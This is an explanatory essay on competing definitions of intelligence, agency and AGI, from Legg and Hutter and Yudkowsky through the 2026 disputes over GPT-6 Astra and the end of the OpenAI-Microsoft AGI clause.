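*What is Intelligence?* (2013), published by MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, calls Legg and Hutter's idea the "optimization power" concept of intelligence. The label is confusing because Yudkowsky's own measure of optimization power differs from Legg and Hutter's measure in every row of the table.

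Legg and Hutter weight environments by simplicity partly because infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight. They also appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. After 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person expects 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) reply that they know of no serious reason to think simple environments more likely than complex ones. This is a fair objection to reading the weights as probabilities, but the weights still have to be unequal, and the objection doesn't settle which environments should get the larger ones.

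The choice of machine can greatly change an agent's score. Switching machines changes the length of any shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, but that length is an exponent in the formula, so a ten-bit change alters a weight by a factor of 1,024. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for any behaviour a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, some machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as one likes. On such a machine, a very short program describes a world that runs normally while the agent does nothing and withholds all reward forever once it acts, and this world outweighs all the others in the sum. Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, but they had no satisfactory test for a natural one.

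Lookup tables show why efficiency belongs in the definition. A program could score almost as well on Legg and Hutter's measure as the theoretically perfect agent by storing that agent's moves for enough early steps in a huge table. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that the measure takes no account of an agent's computation. Yudkowsky's definition would penalise the table for its size.

Nobody can compute Legg and Hutter's score exactly, and they now use it more loosely. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a Google DeepMind team that included both of them, uses the score to picture intelligence as a continuum and does not need exact thresholds. It suggests that the score could count only tasks of current and future human interest. This would bring it closer to what people usually mean by intelligence, but someone would have to choose the tasks.

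### Prediction and steering

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the book's online supplement, starts from examples, much as the 2008 essays recommend. A physicist asked what an engine is might point to a rocket engine, a combustion engine and a hamster wheel, and then to a rock as something that isn't an engine. If pressed, the physicist might add that an engine is anything that converts non-mechanical energy into motion. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise define intelligence by what it does, which they divide into prediction and steering.

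Yudkowsky and Soares argue that there is roughly one good way to score predictions. Suppose an AI thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening. If its score is the probability it gave to what happened, it should exaggerate, because saying 100% earns 0.8 on average, while saying 80% earns 0.68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2; Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.64, leaving out the second term). Scoring by the logarithm of the probability removes this incentive, because a forecaster who says 100% and is wrong gets an infinite penalty. Steering has no such standard, because two equally skilled generals can pursue opposite ends. Even for prediction, the logarithm only scores answers to a given set of questions, so to say whether a good weather forecaster predicts better than a good stock picker, we still have to decide how much each kind of question counts.

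This definition resembles the one for "bachelor" more than Wittgenstein's account of games, since it picks out its members by a single shared function. Like other definitions of this kind, it can cover too much. A bomb converts chemical energy into motion, so it is an engine by the physicist's wording, just as Fodor's exploding paint factory would have "painted" the bystanders. It is also unclear whether an intelligent thing must do both kinds of work, since Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate prediction with the stock market and steering with the chess program Stockfish.

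As Yudkowsky and Soares stress, knowing that something predicts and steers tells us almost nothing about its insides. We can infer much more from knowing that something is a bird, including a good deal about its bones, eggs and ancestry. Their category includes everything in thingspace that lies far enough along one or two dimensions, however scattered it is on the rest. This is a reasonable way to define a word and suits a book about what powerful AI would do, but it supports fewer inferences than a cluster does. If a new machine steers well, we can expect it to reach its goals, but any claim about what those goals will be needs a separate argument.

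### What the word predicts

In *The Futility of Intelligence* (2012), the LessWrong writer XiXiDu asked whether the word "intelligence" predicts anything. XiXiDu takes the claim that an AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology, and thinks it loses nothing when shortened to say that the AI will invent nanotechnology. One commenter answered that "General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent" is informative because it rules out larger numbers, better weapons and luck. Another pointed out that one in sixteen equally matched generals would win four battles in a row by luck alone. The word is therefore hard to test on battles. It is easier to test across tasks, and the first commenter added that a dog would be a terrible general, chess player, mathematician and chef.

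Yudkowsky makes much the same comparison in *General intelligence*, an article for the explanatory website Arbital. Humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains about three times as large, yet they can learn far more kinds of task, including many they did not evolve to do. He uses "general intelligence" to mean whatever explains that difference.

He separates this from human-level performance. People are specially equipped for walking, throwing stones and outwitting one another, and a machine without that equipment might be weaker than a human overall but still very general. He also separates it from IQ, which measures differences among humans. Someone trying to build the first aeroplane should ask how birds stay up at all, not why some pigeons turn faster than others. He cites the psychologist Charles Spearman's finding that pupils' marks in French and English had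 a correlation of 0.67, and says that English marks therefore predict 67% of the variation in French marks. The correct figure is about 45%, because the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation.

The factual question behind the word is how close an AI that can do one thing is to being able to do another. A program that can drive blue cars can almost certainly drive red ones. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could not have tried to win by phoning him at night to disrupt his sleep, because it could learn nothing about phones or people. Someone who proposes to make an AI safe by teaching it only harmless skills is assuming that those skills will not bring it close to having harmful ones.

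Yudkowsky thinks people tend to underestimate how closely related abilities are, because they see the differences between a ship and an anvil but not the mental work that sailors and smiths have in common. The example of Go suggests that people overestimate this too, since some had predicted that only a general AI could play it at a superhuman level. The comparison with chimpanzees is also weaker evidence about machines than about animals. It shows that many abilities arrived together in one lineage, which also had language and could pass on what it learned. A different design could have different gaps, so the dispute over AGI is partly about whether abilities occur together in actual AI systems. Yudkowsky's argument is still the best case for "general intelligence" as a cluster word, because it specifies what the word should let us predict and how the prediction could fail.

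### Whether a definition can be wrong

Yudkowsky and Soares don't object if readers prefer another definition of intelligence, since "Words are just words." This seems to reverse Yudkowsky's earlier position. *37 Ways That Words Can Be Wrong*, which closed his 2008 essays, ends its list with the mistake of thinking that you can define a word any way you like. He compared this to speeding over thin ice and turning the wheel at random because no angle looks special. The list also includes putting things under one word when they don't belong together, drawing a complicated boundary for no reason, and relying on associations that the stated definition leaves out.

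The two statements are compatible if the later one is only about labels. Yudkowsky and Soares guard against unstated associations by saying what they mean by "intelligence" and warning readers not to think of book smarts or consciousness. Readers can still ask whether grouping Stockfish with the stock market is useful, and "words are just words" doesn't answer that question.

A boundary may also have uses other than prediction. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, defended such boundaries in "The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories" (2014). He imagined an ancient king with one ministry for the animals people catch from boats and another for the animals they keep on land. The king makes no mistake by counting whales as fish, because his officials use the category to decide which ministry handles them. Alexander applied the argument to transgender people. He held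 that classifying them by the gender they identify with can spare them great distress, and that drawing the boundary there contradicts no fact about the world.

Zack Davis disagreed in his essays of 2019 and 2021. He has little problem with the king's ministries, since being "caught from boats" is itself worth predicting. He objects to choosing a boundary for its effect on people's feelings or behaviour. He argues that listeners will still use the word to guess at unseen features and will guess worse, so the speaker has in effect misled them.

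Davis is right that information is lost, but whether this misleads anyone depends on what the listeners know. European Union rules on jam count carrots as fruit so that producers can sell carrot jam, and people who know this don't infer that carrots grow on trees. People can deliberately accept a less predictive category for the sake of trade or kindness, but they go wrong if they then use it as evidence for something it no longer predicts. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares's use of "intelligence" misleads only readers who hear that Stockfish does intelligent work and conclude that it must understand something.

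### Agents

"Agent" raises the same difficulty, and the thermostat is the usual borderline case. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed what they call the first formal causal definition of agents. By their definition, an agent is roughly a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world in a different way.

Suppose someone secretly replaces the heater in a room with a cooler. An ordinary thermostat still switches the cooler on whenever the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so by this definition the thermostat is not an agent. A thermostat that learned from the results would reverse its rule and count as an agent, even though the two thermostats had behaved identically until then. The definition is practical because we can use it to predict whether a system will keep pursuing its goal if we change its surroundings. But an engineer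 who had known about the cooler would have built the ordinary thermostat with the opposite rule, so the engineer and the thermostat, treated as one system, do adapt.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) finds a related problem in the method that Kenton and colleagues use to detect agents. Their method finds an agent in a causal diagram of a mouse if the diagram has extra variables for the mechanisms that connect causes to effects, but not if those variables are left out, although the two diagrams are essentially the same model. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* replaces the yes-or-no answer with a continuous score, based on how well we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a goal. Yudkowsky had already noticed in 2008 that this kind of test depends on the observer, since a sufficiently powerful mind could predict people from the workings of their brains without mentioning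 their goals.

David Abel and colleagues make that dependence the main point of "Agency Is Frame-Dependent" (2025). They take four properties that philosophers have thought essential to agency: a boundary between the system and its surroundings, being the source of its own actions, having a goal, and adapting. They argue that each can be judged only relative to a frame of reference. For the thermostat, we have to decide whether the boundary includes the engineer, and whether the goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees or just to close a switch when a metal strip bends. If anything can count as a goal, even a rock achieves the goal of staying where it is. On their argument, we must specify the frame before asking whether the thermostat is an agent, but the question can still have a definite answer, just as a car has a definite speed once we have said whether we are measuring from the road or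 from another car.

In "Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance" (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel instead wanted to know what kind of oversight a system needs. They grade agents on autonomy, efficacy (how much they can affect their environment), the complexity of their goals, and generality. A thermostat has some autonomy because it can run for months without supervision, and a little efficacy because it changes the temperature of a room. Its goal is very simple, and it has only one task. We don't need to decide whether a thermostat is really an agent to see that it needs very little oversight, or that a system with the same autonomy and a wide range of complex goals would need much more.

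## The dispute over what counts as AGI, 2002 to 2026

The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has never had an agreed threshold. Even so, until April 2026, billions of dollars depended on what counted as AGI under a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft.

### A name for the opposite of narrow AI

The researchers who adopted the term AGI in 2002 wanted to contrast their goal with narrow AI, meaning programs that each do one job, such as reading postcodes or spotting credit card fraud. One of them, Ben Goertzel, recalls in George Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that in the 1990s people thought anyone who talked about building thinking machines was a "nutcase".

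According to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, the group needed a book title and had rejected "Real AI". Shane Legg, who later devised the universal intelligence measure with Marcus Hutter, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Yudkowsky took part in the discussion. Around 2005 the group learned that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 article about military technology.

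In 2011 Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom called AGI "the emerging term of art used to denote 'real' AI", a line that jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)* quotes. That wording gives no test for whether a program qualifies, but nobody needed one then because no program came close.

### From far away and from inside

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2026 that AGI had always been a "fuzzy cloud" and that its vagueness had only recently begun to do harm. Definitions differ on whether AGI must match humans or exceed them, and on whether it must do so at every task or only at mental ones. AI capabilities are jagged, so a system can be far above human level at some tasks and below it at others, and can meet one definition years before another. If AI had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, a system would have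 met all these definitions at about the same time.

While every system was well outside the cloud of things people call "AGI", the word gave listeners roughly the right idea. Toner thinks the best systems are now inside that cloud. One speaker may use the word for a chatbot with good tools and another for an AI that could run civilisation without people, and neither may notice the difference.

Toner doesn't mention Yudkowsky, and her cloud is made up of definitions, not objects such as the birds in his clusters. AGI could therefore be a fuzzy cloud even if every definition of it were as exact as that of an odd number. But her remedy is close to his rule of doing without the word. She recommends naming the milestone one has in mind, such as an AI that fully automates AI research, or one that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips.

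Her argument would be weaker if AI systems quickly closed the gaps between the definitions, and they do close some quickly. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar games, OpenAI's score rose from 7.8% in July 2026 to at least 62.7% in September. But the model with the higher score set off the kind of dispute she describes.

### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released that model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended a briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote a few days later that "AGI has arrived". Huxiu reports that about a week before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive,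 Sam Altman, had said the company was not quite at AGI, and that its chief research officer, Mark Chen, had put it 80% of the way there.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman called AGI "this blurry thing" and said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise. He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". This is partly a prediction about how people will use the term "AGI", so a survey would test it better than a benchmark.

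The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published on 10 September, pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition or a test. The society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed since 1950, including Alan Turing's imitation game and Steve Wozniak's challenge to make coffee in a strange kitchen. It found that no test was generally accepted and that nobody had tried Astra on some of them. It also warned against crediting one system with another's abilities. OpenAI had announced a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but a stronger internal model had produced it, and Astra had only formalised and checked it.

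OpenAI reported in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which the company lists under professional work. A percentage also depends on how hard the questions are, so these scores don't show that Astra is better than people at mathematics and worse at office work. Most people would score close to zero on FrontierMath, and OpenAI gives no human score for AutomationBench.

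ARC-AGI-3 does have a human baseline. About 500 members of the public tried the games before the test's launch. Players get no instructions and must work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, where the model carries forward only the notes it has written, and 99.9% on a setup that also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. With the fuller setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

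Which score counts as Astra's depends on where we draw the system's boundary, as with the thermostat and its engineer. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should solve the games on the standard setup, which is also the fairer way to compare companies. A business that wants to know what Astra can do for it should probably look at the other score, since OpenAI says its settings better match real use.

By November, several models were close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These scores are probably from the fuller setup, since *Results* also lists 99.95% for GPT-6. If so, the games can no longer show much difference between the leading companies' models on that setup.

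### Four definitions and the questions behind them

In Yudkowsky's terms, "Is Astra AGI?" is a disguised query, and the rival definitions suggest which questions it stands in for. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that does most economically valuable work better than people can, so the question behind that definition is about jobs. Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation, objected in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and institutions. If so, a change in the labour market could make a system AGI without any change to the system itself.

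François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience, because a system can do familiar tasks from memory. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved the games, but Astra did not need many more. ARC Prize still does not call Astra AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and goals. The number of actions also doesn't measure what a model learned beforehand. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to take in the whole internet first.

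In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues argue that without a concrete definition nobody can see how far AI has to go. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading model of human mental abilities, and adapt human tests to measure each in an AI. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and the total is the AGI score.

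In 2025, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got 10 points each for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 for general knowledge, 7 for reasoning and 6 for hearing. It got 4 each for vision, working memory and retrieving memories, 3 for speed, and none for storing new long-term memories.

The score depends on the choice to use equal weights. If memory storage counted double, GPT-5 would have 57 points out of 110, or 52%. If it didn't count at all, GPT-5 would have 57 out of 90, or 63%. A system could score 90% and still be unable to remember anything new, so the zero for memory is more useful to know than the total. But a numerical definition has an advantage over Brockman's claim, because a claim that a model has reached 100% can turn out to be wrong.

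Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived with the first large language models. Those models were barely articulate, but they could do many things nobody had directly trained them to do, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Yudkowsky used "general intelligence" in a similar way, and he also separated it from human-level performance.

| Definition | Question it stands for | Evidence |
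|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Could AI do most paid work better than people? | Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, but no test covers most paid work |
| Chollet's skill acquisition | Can it learn new things as efficiently as people? | Astra used fewer actions than people in closed games, which don't test open-ended learning |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Does it have the full range of an educated adult's abilities? | GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57% in 2025 |
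| Cross-domain learning | Will skill at one task extend to others? | Language models do many tasks that nobody directly trained them for |

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used several families of definitions to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on human mental tests or on learning, and the result under the economic definition was unclear. One person chose and scored all the definitions, and Astra's results came later, but the table shows the same disagreement among definitions.

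### Whether AGI is a cluster

If the same systems usually met all these definitions, AGI would still be a good cluster word, as "bird" is. People had some reason to expect this, because the only general intelligence they knew was human, and someone who can prove theorems can nearly always book a train and remember yesterday's conversation too. But they formed the concept from one kind of example, before any artificial member existed. Like a factory worker who has seen only one blegg, they couldn't tell which of its features usually go together.

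Skill at different tasks can be correlated across AI models even if each model's level relative to humans varies from task to task. For example, three successive models might be half as good as a person at mathematics, then equally good, then twice as good, while at running a shop they are a twentieth, a tenth and a fifth as good. The two skills would be perfectly correlated across the models, but no model would be at human level in both.

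There is good evidence for the correlation. In "Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models" (2024), David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found that scores on twelve tests rose and fell together across 591 models, which suggests a general factor like the one psychologists find in people. Astra also beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every capability test for which OpenAI published both scores. But companies choose which tests to publish, and they train each new model on many kinds of task. The pattern is looser between companies. In OpenAI's figures, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash beat Claude Fable 5.1 on one coding test, DeepSWE (73.8% to 67.4%), but lost to it on another, Terminal-Bench 4.0 (19.1% to 55.8%).

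There is much weaker evidence that a model's abilities all sit at one level relative to humans. Huxiu describes a March 2026 Google DeepMind paper that found leading models ahead of most people in mathematics and factual memory but behind them in learning from new experience and reading social situations. Huxiu also mentions an AI-run shop in San Francisco that lost $62,000 in four months after falling behind on rent and approving leave too freely, though many human shopkeepers also lose money.

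Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call this kind of profile "strange intelligence". They point out that an IQ test may indicate broader abilities in people, but a language model that does well on one has only shown that it can do such puzzles. Likewise, they argue that failing at a simple task doesn't rule out general intelligence. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, told Information Age he was confident that someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. On Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view, he could be right and Astra could still have outstanding general intelligence, just as people have general intelligence even though they can't communicate with dolphins by echolocation.

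Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that any single score for general intelligence is arbitrary, because other weights would be just as plausible and give a very different result. This objection is overstated for rankings of AI models, since most sets of weights produce nearly the same order when abilities are highly correlated across models. It is much stronger against comparisons with humans. In the three-model example, the last model is above human level if mathematics counts most and below it if shopkeeping does.

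Describing an AI model as "more capable" is useful because it helps us predict how the model will do on other tests. "Human-level" is much less useful, but most definitions of AGI depend on it. How we weight different abilities would stop mattering if a system were better than people at everything, but that is closer to what people mean by superintelligence.

### Whether to drop the word

Some researchers would abandon the term "AGI". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) argues that humans are not general in the first place. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, who is a great chess player only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that beats him. The paper concludes that definitions based on human abilities contradict the word "general", and that definitions demanding success at everything can't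 be satisfied with finite resources.

They would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that people do and can also fill gaps in human skills. They emphasize how fast a system learns, which is useful because researchers can measure learning speed. But a misleading name is not a strong reason to drop a word. "Atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", and physicists kept the word after they split the atom. People would also have to decide which tasks are important, so they could argue about the new term in much the same way.

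Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that the vagueness is useful to companies, which use the promise of AGI to attract private and public money and to avoid accountability. Information Age reports that Altman has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", which gives their argument some support. Their account explains the word's later popularity better than its origin among researchers whom hardly anyone took seriously. It also doesn't show what the systems can do. Hanna and Bender describe chatbots as proficient only at predicting words, but that description is a poor guide to a model that can operate ordinary software and solve research-level mathematics problems.

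### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Contracts and laws need a boundary that both sides can apply, even if no natural one exists. OpenAI and Microsoft spent almost seven years trying to agree on one for AGI. Simon Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) begins with their first deal, in July 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened, and Fortune (2025) says Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

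A 2023 agreement, made public through press reports, added a financial test. OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accountants could apply this test far more easily than the charter's definition. But because it measured profit, it might count a very profitable narrow product as AGI and would exclude even a brilliant system if nobody could sell it.

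OpenAI (2025) announced in October that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even if the panel verified AGI before then, but it would lose its rights to confidential research methods when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. The panel addressed the conflict of interest that Aguilera Briones stresses, because OpenAI, which stood to gain from a declaration, could no longer make one alone. The experts would still need a definition to apply. In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that the contractual definition and the process had not changed.

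Two months later they replaced the test with dates. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, Microsoft's licence runs until 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. According to Huxiu, when a reporter at the Astra briefing asked Brockman whether he was formally declaring AGI, he confirmed that the word no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and said it had become more of a spiritual concept.

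OpenAI still uses fixed thresholds for specific dangers. Axios reports that the company slowed Astra's release to add safety tests because the model might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI decided that Astra had reached it, and did not need to settle whether Astra was AGI to decide this.
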